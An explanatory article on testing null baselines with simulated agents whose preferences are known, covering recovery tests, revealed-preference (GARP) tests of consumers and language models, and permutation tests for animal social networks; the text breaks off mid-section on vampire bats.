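# Testing null baselines for agent preferences with agents whose preferences are known

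## How agents with known preferences test a null baseline

Researchers cannot observe preferences directly, so they infer them from choices, such as what a consumer buys, where an animal spends its day, which way a program turns in a maze, or which answer a language model picks from a list. But choices also depend on what the environment makes easy, likely or possible. An elk that spends most of its time in forest may prefer forest, or may live where there is little else. To separate these explanations, researchers work out a *null baseline*, the behaviour they would expect from an agent without the preference in the same environment, and interpret a clear departure from it as preference.

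If the baseline is wrong, the conclusions about preferences will be wrong too, and data from real agents will not reveal the mistake because nobody knows what those agents prefer. To check the baseline, an experimenter writes one program that prefers something by a chosen amount and another that has no preference for it, puts both in the environment, and runs the analysis meant for the real agents on their choices. In this *recovery test*, the experimenter can count how often the analysis correctly identifies each program's preference or lack of one.

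### Forty choices among four doors

Suppose an agent makes 40 choices among four doors, all equally easy to reach. Three doors lead to room A and one leads to room B. The agent has no preference between the rooms and picks each door with probability 1/4, independently of its other choices. On average, it therefore enters room A on 30 of its 40 choices, or 75%.

Suppose an analyst overlooks the doors and assumes that an indifferent agent should enter each of two rooms half the time. The obvious choice is a binomial test, which gives the probability of a count at least this lopsided if the true share were 50%. With 40 choices and the usual two-sided 5% level, the analyst declares a preference when the agent enters room A at least 27 times or at most 13 times. An agent that picks doors at random enters A at least 27 times in 89.7% of runs, so the analyst usually reports a preference for A that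 doesn't exist. With 80 choices, this error becomes more common, occurring in 99.5% of runs.

The repair is to set the null at 75%. The cut-offs become 36 or more and 24 or fewer, and the test now reports a preference in 4.2% of indifferent agents. (It cannot hit 5% exactly because counts are whole numbers. A stricter convention, with at most 2.5% in each tail, lowers the bottom cut-off to 23 and the error rate to 2.8%.)

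To measure the other kind of error, missing a real preference, the experimenter gives the agent a preference for A by weighting each A door twice as heavily as the B door. The weights are 2, 2, 2 and 1, so the agent enters A on 6/7 of its choices, or about 34 times in 40, which is below the 36 needed for detection. The test detects the preference in only 30.6% of runs, under either convention.

The table gives the exact share of runs in which each test reports a preference in either direction. It also adds two agents that lean towards B.

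| Agent | Share of choices for A | Null set at 50% | Null set at 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No preference | 75% | 89.7% | 4.2% |
| Each A door has double weight | 85.7% | 99.9% | 30.6% |
| B door has double weight | 60% | 21.2% | 56.0% |
| B door has triple weight | 50% | 3.8% | 92.3% |

The wrong null has a 99.9% detection rate on the agent that favours A because it reports a preference for A in nearly every agent. Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, a tutorial for medical statisticians, warn readers to treat power with caution when a test fails to control its false positives, as the wrong null does here. It performs even worse on the agents that favour B. When the B door has triple weight, it almost always misses the strong preference. When the B door has double weight, its detection rate is 21.2%, but nearly all of those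 detections wrongly report a preference for A.

The doors, together with how easily the agent can reach each of them, form its *opportunity set*, which ecologists call availability. The agent that picks doors uniformly is a *no-preference agent*, one that lacks the preference under test. The experimenter has to state how such an agent chooses instead. An agent that repeats its last door on half its choices and picks at random on the rest also has no preference between rooms and enters A 75% of the time on average. But its counts vary much more between runs, so the corrected test would flag it as having a preference in more than one run in five.

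A *planted preference* has a known direction and strength. Here the strength is a twofold weight, or log 2 ≈ 0.69 on the log scale. The raw share is a poor measure of strength because the same twofold weight moves it by 11 points here but would move it by 17 if each room had one door.

The *false-positive rate* is the share of no-preference agents in which the analysis reports a preference. With the corrected null, it is 4.2%. The *false-negative rate* is the share of agents with a planted preference of a given strength in which the analysis reports none. For a twofold weight, it is 69.4%. *Power* is one minus the false-negative rate, or 30.6% in this case, and is meaningful only for a stated preference strength and number of choices. (Economists who test consumers for rationality use the word "power" differently, as the next section explains.) These figures assume that the analyst has counted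 the doors correctly and that the agent can reach them equally easily. They can change substantially if either assumption is false.

### The steps of a recovery test

The same procedure works when nobody can compute the answer by hand, which is the usual situation.

1. State the null baseline and everything it assumes. For the doors, that means three doors out of four, equal access, and choices that do not depend on earlier choices.
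2. Build no-preference agents and agents with planted preferences, and put both in the environment that the real agents face.
3. Run the analysis on them unchanged, with the same code, cut-offs and exclusion rules.
4. Tabulate the errors: preferences reported in no-preference agents, planted preferences missed, and planted preferences reported in the wrong direction.
5. Repeat across preference strengths and sample sizes.

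Steps 2 and 3 are easy to get wrong. Resampling data from a real study that found no significant preference does not produce agents without preferences. Morris and colleagues point out that a trial with a non-significant result still has some non-zero effect in its data, and resampling with replacement creates a population in which that effect is exactly true. The simulated agents would therefore have a small preference. A permutation test is a different operation, because it shuffles the data to break the link of interest. Morris and colleagues also warn against confusing the information available to the simulator with the information available to the estimator. In the four-door case, the analysis can legitimately use the figure of 75% only if researchers would also know the number of doors in the real study.

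The choice of denominator matters in step 4. *Investigating Lexical Change through Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns* (2025), a study of how languages come to use one word for several meanings, has a good model for the table, which sorts recovered parameters into correct results, false positives, false negatives and sign errors. Between 80% and 94% are correct, fewer than 5% are false positives, and none has the wrong sign. Those percentages are shares of all the simulated values, including the ones with a real effect, whereas a false-positive rate as used here divides by the null cases alone. If half of the simulated values were truly zero, 4 false positives in 100 values would mean a rate of 8%.

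One way to avoid the ambiguity is to simulate each case twice, once with the null true and once with the alternative true, as *Simulation Studies For Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Methods For Univariate Data* (2024) does. Each power figure then comes with a false-positive rate for the same case.

For step 5, Morris and colleagues recommend crossing the factors where computing time allows, since changing them one at a time can hide interactions. For the four doors with the correct null, crossing strength with sample size gives these detection rates:

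| Weight of each A door (B door = 1) | 40 choices | 80 choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no preference) | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 30.6% | 64.6% |
| 3 | 62.9% | 94.6% |
| 4 | 80.9% | 99.2% |

A null result after 40 choices is therefore weak evidence against a twofold preference, but fairly good evidence against a fourfold one. Which row of the table to emphasise is a matter of judgement, and people disagree about it. Piray (2025) concluded from a power analysis that about 60–80% of studies using computational models of behaviour are underpowered. *Effect size assumptions in power analyses of computational modelling studies*, a reply, objects that this figure depends on how strongly the population is assumed to favour one model over another, and that Piray hardly varied or justified that assumption. *Optimistic and pessimistic assumptions in Piray's power analysis for computational model selection*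 similarly argues that some of the assumptions bias the power estimates upwards and others downwards. Neither objection shows that the studies had adequate power, but both support printing the whole table rather than a single cell.

### Parameter recovery and model recovery

Cognitive modellers, who fit mathematical models of learning and decision-making to people's choices, routinely run recovery tests. The standard guide, *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019), describes two kinds. *Parameter recovery* checks whether an analysis returns the parameter values used to simulate an agent. *Model recovery* checks whether the analysis correctly identifies which kind of agent produced the data.

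The running example is a choice between two slot machines that pay out with probability 0.2 and 0.8. A simulated learner plays 1,000 times. It keeps a value Q for each machine, and after each play it moves the chosen machine's Q toward the reward by a fraction α, the learning rate, of the gap between them. It chooses each machine with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where the exponential has the same role as the weight on a door. The learner picks at random when β = 0 and nearly always picks the machine it values more when β is large.

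Wilson and Collins drew 1,000 pairs of α and β, simulated a learner for each pair, fitted the model to the resulting choices, and compared the fitted values with the true ones. Agreement was fairly good overall and best for β between 1 and 10. Outside that range, the estimates of both α and β were worse. When β is very high, the agent almost always chooses the better machine, so increasing β further hardly changes its choices, which makes β hard to estimate from them. Wilson and Collins therefore advise simulating over the range of values that real subjects show.

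They also advise plotting recovered values against true ones instead of relying on a correlation, which can be perfect even when every estimate is double the true value. A correlation well above chance is also weak evidence of good recovery. In *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex*, a study of human learning, the correlations between true and fitted parameters ranged from 0.50 to 0.91, all far above 0.081, the 95th percentile under random shuffling. But a correlation of 0.50 leaves three quarters of the variance unexplained. Averaging correlations across parameters can also hide which ones are recovered poorly. The best-fitting model in *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which concerns how people learn what others value, had a mean recovery correlation of 0.63 across seven parameters, and its exponents tended to be recovered least reliably.

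Bias is the more dangerous failure for anyone measuring preferences, because one property of the agent can be mistaken for another. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) reports that, for true learning rates above 0.5, the average estimate hardly changed with the true rate and depended mostly on how noisy the agent's choices were. Two groups that learn at the same speed but differ in noise would look like fast and slow learners. Wilson and Collins show a milder version of this problem. They simulated learners that favored the left-hand machine and fitted a model with no term for that bias. Estimates of both α and β got worse, and adding the term greatly improved them. An analyst who forgets the doors makes the same kind of mistake, because the effect of an influence left out of the model ends up in the estimate of something else.

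For model recovery, Wilson and Collins simulated five kinds of agent on the slot machines, 100 times each, and fitted all five models to every dataset. They ranged from one that presses buttons at random to one that combines learning from reward with a habit of repeating itself. The results go into a *confusion matrix*, with a row for each model that generated data and a column for each model that could fit best. Perfect recovery puts every case on the diagonal. The four-door test with the correct null has a small confusion matrix of its own:

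| True agent | Analysis reports no preference | Analysis reports a preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No preference | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| Each A door has double weight | 69.4% | 30.6% |

In the noisier version of the slot-machine simulation, the analysis correctly identified the random agent every time, so it produced no false positives, but it identified the most complex agent in only 30% of cases. A researcher with real data knows which model fitted best and wants to know what kind of agent produced the data. Wilson and Collins calculate this from the identification rates using Bayes' rule, assuming that all five kinds of agent are equally common, and call the result the *inversion matrix*. When the random model fitted best, the agent was random only 54% of the time, because on average about a fifth of the datasets from the other four models were also fitted best by the random model. When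 the most complex model fitted best, it was the right one 97% of the time.

The same inversion can be done for the doors. If half the agents in a population have the twofold preference and half have none, a reported preference is real 88% of the time, and a report of no preference is right only 58% of the time. If one agent in ten has the preference, a reported preference is real only about 45% of the time, even though the error rates are the same.

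Their random agent also shows why step 1 requires stating what a no-preference agent does. The agent ignores rewards but may favour one button, with a bias drawn anywhere between 0 and 1. It therefore counts as a no-preference agent in a study of reward, but not in a study of buttons, where it may have a strong preference.

Models are especially hard to tell apart when one contains the other. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025), which models a standard laboratory test of planning, found that its fullest model was often mistaken for simpler ones, probably because it includes all of their learning rules. Preference studies usually have this structure, since an agent with no preference is the same as one whose preference has zero strength. A weak enough preference will always look like none, so the useful question is how weak a preference can get before the analysis fails to detect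 it.

Wilson and Collins call even successful recovery a "best-case scenario" because the model that generated the data is among the models fitted to it, which isn't guaranteed with real agents.

### How many simulated agents an error rate needs

The four-door rates above are exact because the binomial distribution supplies them. Most recovery tests have to estimate their rates from a finite number of simulated agents, and the estimates have sampling error like any other proportion. If the true rate is p and the experimenter simulates R independent agents, the standard error of the estimated rate is

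√(p(1 − p)/R).

If the true false-positive rate is 5%, the standard error of the measured rate is 2.2 percentage points with 100 agents and 0.7 with 1,000. About 95% of the time, the measured rate would fall between 1% and 9% with 100 agents, and between 3.6% and 6.4% with 1,000. A hundred agents are plenty to expose the naive null, which has a 90% error rate, but too few to distinguish a 5% error rate from an 8% one. The standard error is largest for rates near 50%, where it is 1.6 points with 1,000 agents, and halving it always takes four times as many agents.

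These are numbers of agents, not choices per agent. Simulating more agents estimates the power of a 40-choice study more precisely but does not change that power, which is 30.6%.

Papers vary widely in how many agents or datasets they simulate. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* simulated 100 agents per model, and *A drift-diffusion model of temporal generalization outperforms existing models*, on how people judge durations, used 1,250 datasets per model. *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* simulated only 10 datasets for each of six models, with 50 simulated participants per dataset, and reported 100% recovery for all six. For any one model, ten successes out of ten are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26%.

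Few people report this uncertainty. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from the 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine*, and 93 of them did not mention the standard error of their performance figures. They counted 87 that reported a number of repetitions, of which four gave a reason for it. By contrast, *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) set its numbers of runs in advance from the variances in a pilot, never redrew a run, and did not change the numbers after seeing a main result. That last rule matters particularly for a null baseline, because an experimenter who adds agents until the false-positive rate falls to 5% has determined the result by choosing when to stop.

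## Random consumers and the power of rationality tests

By the 1980s, economists were running a kind of recovery test on consumers. They ask whether a consumer's purchases fit any stable ranking of baskets, which is a broader question than which of two rooms an agent prefers. The standard test is the *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP), and economists check it using simulated consumers who spend their money at random.

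### What GARP requires

If a consumer buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, economists say that she reveals a preference for A over B. The preference is strict if B would have cost less than A. If she also reveals a preference for B over C, her choices rank A above C. GARP requires that if her choices rank A above B, directly or through a chain of such preferences, she never buys B when A would have cost less.

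Suppose a consumer has 2 to spend each day on two goods, x and y. On the first day x costs 1 and y costs 2, so her budget line is x + 2y = 2. On the second day the prices swap, so the line is 2x + y = 2. She buys 0.4 of x and 0.8 of y on the first day, then 0.8 of x and 0.4 of y on the second. Each day she spends all her money, although the other day's basket would have cost only 1.6. Each basket therefore ranks strictly above the other, so no stable ranking fits both choices.

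Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function, one in which more is always better, would have produced them. Because a single slip is enough to fail the test, researchers also report the *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI). This relaxes the test by counting a passed-over basket only if it cost less than a set fraction of the budget. The index is the largest fraction at which all contradictions disappear. It is 1.6/2, or 0.8, for the consumer above and 1 for a fully consistent consumer. Many studies accept anything above 0.95, a cut-off that Hal Varian proposed for what he admitted were mainly sentimental reasons.

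A consumer can also pass because her budgets make failure impossible. If prices stay the same and her income doubles, the two budget lines never cross, and nothing she buys can violate GARP. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, relay this worry about annual household data, in which incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly stable.

### Counting the random consumers who pass

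Bronars (1987) proposed a way to measure the problem, using Gary Becker's 1962 idea that an irrational consumer might pick any point on her budget line with equal probability. The experimenter simulates many such consumers and gives them the same budgets as the real ones. The share of simulated consumers who violate GARP is the *Bronars power* of the design.

The formal null hypothesis in this literature is rationality, so "power" means the probability of rejecting rationality when the consumer is random. If we instead treat passing the test as evidence of preferences, the random consumer is the no-preference agent, a random consumer who passes is a false positive, and Bronars power is one minus the false-positive rate.

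The two budgets above do very badly by this measure. Their lines cross where x and y both equal 2/3. On the first line x runs from 0 to 2, and she could also have afforded the baskets with x below 2/3, a third of the line, on the second day. By symmetry, a third of the second line was affordable on the first day. She violates GARP only if both choices land in those thirds, which has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Bronars power is therefore 11%, and 89% of random consumers look rational.

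More choices make the test more powerful. If each budget comes up m times, a random consumer violates GARP when at least one choice on each line falls in the affordable third, which has probability (1 − (2/3)^m)².

| Times each budget appears | Total choices | Random consumers who violate GARP | Random consumers who pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 30.9% | 69.1% |
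| 5 | 10 | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| 10 | 20 | 96.6% | 3.4% |

Adding a new budget raises the violation rate more than repeating an old one. A third choice on the line x + y = 4/3, which runs through the same crossing point, raises the rate from 11.1% to 33.3%, while repeating one of the original budgets would raise it only to 18.5%. Tolerating small mistakes lowers the rate. If the analyst accepts any CCEI of at least 0.95, the rate for the original two budgets falls from 11.1% to 9%.

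### Different ways of being random

Bronars proposed two other kinds of random consumer. One draws budget shares that cluster closer to an equal split, and the other draws shares centred on what real subjects spent on average. Andreoni and colleagues simulated all three kinds on the budgets from two experiments. In one, subjects divided tokens between themselves and another person at varying exchange rates. In the other, they traded the size of a prize against the probability of winning it. Andreoni and colleagues also simulated a fourth kind, which picks at random from the choices real subjects made on each budget. The table gives the share of each group that violated GARP.

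| How the consumer chooses | Giving experiment | Gambling experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniformly on the budget line | 75% | 91% |
| Shares bunched near an equal split | 59% | 80% |
| Shares centred on subjects' averages | 44% | 86% |
| Draws from subjects' pooled choices | 77% | 75% |
| Real subjects | 9% | 44% |

In the giving experiment, between 23% and 56% of random consumers pass, depending on how "random" is defined. The definition can even change which experiment looks more convincing. *Predictive success*, a measure that Beatty and Crawford (2011) adapted from Reinhard Selten, is the pass rate of real consumers minus that of random ones. With uniform random consumers, the giving experiment scores 91 − 25 = 66 points and the gambling experiment scores 56 − 9 = 47. With shares centred on subjects' averages, the giving experiment scores 35 and the gambling experiment 42. The measure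 also shows that the design with the two budgets above could never have provided much evidence, because its score cannot exceed 11 points even if every real consumer passes.

Andreoni and colleagues prefer random consumers built from observed behaviour, because uniform choices can include baskets that real people never choose. If budgets cross far from the baskets people buy, the test has little chance of exposing a real inconsistency, however many uniform consumers fail it. The same two budgets can illustrate their pooling method. One consumer likes y, and buys (0.4, 0.8) on the first day and (0.4, 1.2) on the second. Another likes x, and buys (1.2, 0.4) and then (0.8, 0.4). Both satisfy GARP. But if the experimenter draws one basket at random from each day's pair, a quarter of the synthetic consumers have (0.4, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.4), the contradictory pair from before. If both consumers had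 bought mostly the cheaper good each day, no mixture would violate GARP. The power of the same budgets can therefore be 25% or zero, depending on the observed choices, compared with 11% for uniform choices.

Pooling subjects' choices mixes different tastes, which creates contradictions that no single person would commit. Andreoni and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing mostly from subjects who chose similarly on the other budgets. As they tighten that restriction, the random consumers' violation rate in the giving experiment falls from 77% to 36% and then 15%, closer to the 9% in the real data. No setting is clearly right, so they recommend looking at the whole curve of violation rates across settings.

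They also propose adding noise to each subject's own choices until 5% of the noisy copies violate GARP. A pass means more when people's ordinary errors exceed that amount of noise. In the giving experiment, more than 85% of choices used multiples of ten for both amounts, so rounding alone introduces some error. They estimate that rounding error would give at least 38% of the subjects' tests enough power, and that errors twice as large would give about 95% of them enough. The 28% of subjects who kept everything every time are harder to assess, because they have no reason to round and it would take a lot of noise to make them inconsistent.

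### Consumers who are only partly random

All these simulated consumers are random through and through, whereas the four-door example showed that an error rate needs a stated preference strength. Hjertstrand (2019), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, supplies something close to that by making only part of the spending random. Each simulated budget share is

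(1 − λ) × observed share + λ × random share,

where λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 the consumer is Bronars's uniform one, and at λ = 0 she is the real subject. Hjertstrand applied this to subjects who passed GARP on 8 or 11 budgets in the giving experiment, and to 76 subjects in a similar experiment with 50 budgets. Most of the latter violated GARP, so he loosened the test for each subject by the amount needed for that subject to pass. The table gives the average probability that a simulated consumer fails.

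| Random part of spending | 8 budgets | 11 budgets | 50 budgets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 12% | 7% | 41% |
| 30% | 16% | 29% | 62% |
| 50% | 28% | 39% | 80% |
| 70% | 47% | 72% | 91% |
| 100% | 74% | 94% | 99% |

On eight budgets, a consumer who allocates half of her money at random still passes the rationality test 72% of the time on average. Pass rates also differ widely between subjects. With 10% random spending on eight budgets, the simulated copies of at least half the subjects never fail.

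The results also depend on where the random part is centred. When Hjertstrand centred it on each subject's own shares, fully random spending failed only 37% of the time on 8 budgets and 27% on 11. This is partly because a subject who keeps everything has shares of 100% and 0%, and random shares with those averages can never differ from them. Hjertstrand leaves readers to decide how much randomness is too much.

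### Making random behaviour the null

Bronars power and its successors are used to evaluate experimental designs, but not to test whether a particular consumer is doing better than chance. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) built a test for this in *Are consumers rational?*, with random behaviour as the null hypothesis and approximate utility maximisation as the alternative.

Their test is a permutation test that represents each basket by its proportions, such as two parts cereal to one part milk.

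1. Compute the CCEI of the consumer's real choices.
2. Keep every day's prices and spending as they were, but shuffle the proportions among the days.
3. Compute the CCEI of each shuffled dataset.
4. Take as the p-value the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real choices.

If the consumer picks her proportions without regard to the budget, every ordering of them is equally likely. A test at the 5% level then wrongly rejects random behaviour at most 5% of the time, however many choices she makes and whichever proportions she tends to pick. The analyst therefore doesn't have to assume that random choices are uniformly distributed. In one artificial example with nine choices, the consumer has a CCEI of 0.984, well above the usual cut-off. Of the 362,880 possible orderings, 2.49% score at least as high, so the test rejects random behaviour at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

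The test loses power in small samples. The original ordering always counts as one of the shuffles, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/2 with two choices or 1/6 with three. At the 5% level, the test needs at least four choices to detect anything. Cherchye and colleagues ran the test on simulated near-maximisers, 100 datasets at a time. "Power" means the same here as it did for the four doors. These are the detection rates at the 5% level, with two goods and consumers whose choices satisfy GARP at three levels of efficiency.

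| Choices | Efficiency 0.99 | Efficiency 0.95 | Efficiency 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| 8 | 22% | 8% | 7% |
| 10 | 63% | 44% | 39% |
| 14 | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

With six choices, the test hardly ever detects even a nearly perfect maximiser. With eight choices and an efficiency of 0.99, the detection rate rises with the number of goods, from 22% for two to 61% for four and 87% for eight.

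On real data, the test separates two cases that look alike under the CCEI. In the 50-budget giving experiment, it rejected random behaviour at the 5% level for 82% of subjects. Among 494 supermarket shoppers observed over two years, it rejected random behaviour for only 30%, even though their average CCEI was 0.95, which many studies would accept as rational. For the other shoppers, shuffled versions of their purchases scored well often enough that a high CCEI is only weak evidence of rationality.

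But this null includes some consumers who have preferences. Cherchye and colleagues describe a household in which Ann and Bob are equally likely to do the weekly shopping. Ann always buys two units of cereal and one of milk, and Bob always buys one of cereal and two of milk. Each has a definite preference, yet the household exactly meets the definition of a random consumer. So does a single person who insists on fixed proportions, because shuffling identical proportions changes nothing. Cherchye and colleagues note that an analyst could shuffle budget shares instead, but the null would then include people who always spend, say, 60% of their money on food, which is also a consistent preference. The test detects a consistent response to prices, which people with strong preferences may not show.

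### How large a departure a sample can reveal

A consumer can also be irrational without being random, by making the same smooth mistake every time. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, ask how many choices it takes to detect her irrationality. They assume no particular model of irrationality, only that small changes in prices and income cause limited changes in what she buys.

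The analyst observes a consumer's choices at randomly drawn prices. With enough choices, any smooth rule that fits the data must be close to her true rule everywhere, including at prices the analyst never saw. If her true rule is further than some distance ε from every rational rule, then no rational rule can fit the data, and the test rejects rationality with high probability. The same reasoning gives the smallest departure from rationality that a fixed number of choices can reliably reveal. Passing the test rules out only departures larger than that.

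The guarantee is conservative. With four goods, halving the departure multiplies the sample size it requires by at least 64. For their simulations, they took consumers with standard preferences over four goods, added a systematic distortion of known size, and found the smallest sample that exposed it 90% of the time. Halving the distortion raised that sample size by only about 37%. If the logarithms in their fitted line are natural, the line implies about 84 choices for the smallest distortion they tried and 27 for the largest. Both figures are probably optimistic, because prices varied more in the simulations than they usually do in real data.

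Gauthier and colleagues describe their theorems mainly as existence results, because using them requires knowing how smooth the consumer's behaviour is and how prices were drawn. The theorems also do not replace Bronars's check, because the main results do not cover a consumer who picks at random and so has no fixed rule linking prices to purchases.

### Language models as consumers

Researchers have since given the same tests to language models. In an early example, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, asked the now superseded GPT-3.5-Turbo to divide 100 points between two goods on 25 budgets. They ran 100 repetitions for each of four kinds of goods: risky assets, payments now or later, money for oneself or a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. Depending on the goods, 81 to 95 of the 100 repetitions satisfied GARP exactly. On the same budgets, 99.9%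 of simulated subjects who chose uniformly at random violated it. The test's false-positive rate for uniform consumers is therefore about 0.1%, so uniform random choice cannot explain the model's results.

A fixed habit could still satisfy GARP. For example, a program that always puts 50 points on each good satisfies it on any set of budgets without using the prices. Chen and colleagues' preference estimates count against that explanation for GPT. They fitted a curvature parameter that would be 0 for a consumer with constant spending shares. For GPT it was between 0.47 and 0.52 in all four domains, which means GPT was moving points towards the cheaper good.

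That consistency depended heavily on wording. In the main condition, the prompt gave prices as the number of units one point buys. When Chen and colleagues instead gave the number of points one unit costs, with the same budgets, the average CCEI fell from at least 0.997 to between 0.70 and 0.90. Replacing the free choice with 11 options from the budget line lowered it to between 0.78 and 0.91. People's scores also fell, but by less. Bronars power does not measure this kind of instability, because it depends on the budgets and not the prompt.

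Chen and colleagues also checked whether GPT bought less of a good as its relative price rose, and treated a correlation of zero between relative price and relative quantity as no response. Zero is the wrong null because a consumer who splits her points at random still tends to get less of the more expensive good, since the same points buy fewer units of it. Her correlation is therefore negative on average. GPT's correlations in the main condition, all below −0.95, are too strong for this to matter much. With the reworded prices they ranged from −0.50 to 0.27, and a random baseline would change how weak that response looks.

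*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) applied a test similar to the permutation test to moral views. In October 2024, Seror asked 39 models to rate their agreement with five statements from 0 to 5, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. Each model first rated the statements freely, then completed 160 rounds in which it picked one of 100 listed combinations of ratings. A budget-like constraint on these combinations meant that moving closer to its preferred answer on one statement required moving further from it on another. For each model, Seror then generated 1,000 random datasets by drawing uniformly from the lists the model had seen, and compared the model's CCEI with those of the random datasets.

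Unlike the null of Cherchye and colleagues, this one draws new answers rather than shuffling the model's own. It suits the setting in one respect, since several models chose "Option 1" in every round, which amounts to picking at random because the lists were in random order.

Seven of the 39 models passed at the 5% level. With that many models, some would pass even if all of them answered at random. The last column of the table gives the binomial probability of at least as many passes as Seror found if every model answered at random and independently of the others.

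| Level | Models that passed | Expected by chance | Probability of at least that many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2 | 0.4 | 5.8% |
| 5% | 7 | 2.0 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 9 | 3.9 | 1.3% |

Seven is more than luck would usually produce, so at least some of the models probably answer somewhat consistently. But the independence assumption is doubtful. Seror describes the prompts as identical across models, and if that includes the lists of options, then all the models that always answered "Option 1" produced the same data and passed or failed together. That would make large counts more common by chance than the table suggests.

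The evidence about individual models is weaker. About two of the seven passes could be luck, and the count doesn't show which two. A strict correction for 39 tests would require a model to beat all but one of its 1,000 random datasets. Seror notes that every provider had at least one model that passed at the 5% level, and takes this as a sign that consistency is not confined to particular providers. But a provider with eight random models would have a one-in-three chance of at least one pass. An easier check than a strict correction is to run the seven again on fresh lists, since a random model has only a 5% chance of passing a second time.

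The 32 models that did not pass at the 5% level are just as hard to interpret. Each constraint allows 521 combinations of answers, but the model sees only 100 of them, so a model's favourite combination would be on the list only 19% of the time. Seror acknowledges that this can force violations on a consistent model, which is one reason he compares models with random data instead of requiring a perfect score. Planted preferences could be used to estimate how often a consistent model would pass, by simulating models that have a known ideal answer and choose the nearest available option from the same lists.

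## Simulated animals without social preferences

Biologists who study wild animals often have to work out which companions an animal could have met before they can infer which ones it prefers, whereas economists know the budgets their subjects face. The biologists record which animals turn up together and treat pairs that meet more often than expected as preferred companions.

These records become a *social network*, in which each animal is a node and each pair has an edge whose weight measures how often the two associate. A common weight is the *simple ratio index*, the number of sampling periods in which observers saw the pair together divided by the number in which they saw at least one of them. An animal's *weighted degree* is the sum of its edge weights, a rough measure of how sociable it is.

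Animals that use the same places can often be found together even if they have no preference for each other's company. Suppose that bats sleep in one of two trees and choose a tree each night without regard to each other. Two bats that each spend 80% of nights in the first tree will share a tree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of nights. A bat that spends 80% of nights in the second tree will share a tree with either of them on only 32% of nights. An analyst who expected every pair to meet equally often would wrongly infer that the first two bats prefer each other to the third.

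Movement has a similar effect, because an animal that moves more meets more others. Uneven observation also distorts the network. Suppose an animal always travels in a group of ten, but observers recognise it only 90% of the time. Farine and Carter (2021), in *Permutation tests for hypothesis testing with animal social network data*, point out that its weighted degree falls by 0.9, while that of each companion falls by only 0.1, so it appears less social than its companions. In one study of vulturine guineafowl, observers could identify adults from any direction by their leg bands, but juveniles only from the right side, where they had wing marks.

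### Shuffling sightings and shuffling identities

Biologists use two kinds of permutation test on these networks. A *pre-network permutation* (or datastream permutation) shuffles the raw sightings and builds a new network from them. In the version Bejder, Fletcher and Bräger introduced in 1998, the analyst repeatedly swaps two animals from different groups. If A and B were in one group and C and D in another, swapping A with C puts C with B and A with D. The swaps don't change the size of any group or the number of times each animal was seen, but after many of them the data retain little of who associated with whom. The analyst can also restrict swaps to sightings from the same day or place, so that the shuffled data preserve when or where each animal was seen.

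A *node permutation* keeps the edges of the finished network fixed and shuffles the animals' identities, along with traits such as sex or age. If three of the six animals in a network are female, every shuffled version still has three females and the same edges, but the females may occupy different positions.

| | Pre-network permutation | Node permutation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the analyst shuffles | Individual sightings | Identities or traits in the finished network |
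| What stays fixed | Group sizes, sightings per animal, and any chosen limits of time and place | Every edge and its weight |
| Null hypothesis | Animals associate at random within those limits | The trait is unrelated to position in the observed network |

Limits on shuffling that are too loose leave effects of space in the result, but tightening them too far can build real preferences into the null. For example, *High-resolution tracking of hyrax social interactions highlights nighttime drivers of animal sociality* had no direct data on where the hyraxes were, so it used an algorithm to find groups that associated often and shuffled only within those groups. If some groups formed because their members liked each other, the shuffled data would preserve that preference as though it were an effect of shared territory.

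### Bats that prefer nobody

Vampire bats groom each other, which takes time and energy, so biologists treat grooming as better evidence of a relationship than sharing a roost. But a bat can only groom the bats near it. *Hierarchically embedded scales of movement shape the social networks of vampire bats* (Hartman, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) simulates the grooming networks that form when bats have no preference for which roost they sleep in, where in the roost they settle, or whom they groom.

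The simulated bats move on three nested scales. Each of the 11 roosts has four places where a cluster of bats can form. Once a day, after foraging, a bat may change roosts. Once an hour, it may move to another cluster in the same roost. Each minute, it has a 1.8% chance of grooming, and it may switch to another partner in the cluster. At every scale, the chance of a switch depends on the time since the last one. Hartman and colleagues took the switching rates from real bats. Wild bats changed roosts about 0.8 times a day, and captive bats changed clusters 4.5 times and grooming partners 14.5 times a day.

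They simulated five versions of the colony, which differed in whether some bats were more mobile than others and, if so, on which scales. They ran each version with 100 bats and with 200, and repeated each of these ten simulations 100 times. Each run covered 15 days.

To look for preferences, they used a standard measure called *social differentiation*, which is the standard deviation of the edge weights divided by their mean. Bats with favourite partners should have some heavy edges and many light ones, so researchers usually take a higher value than in the shuffled data as a sign of preferred relationships.

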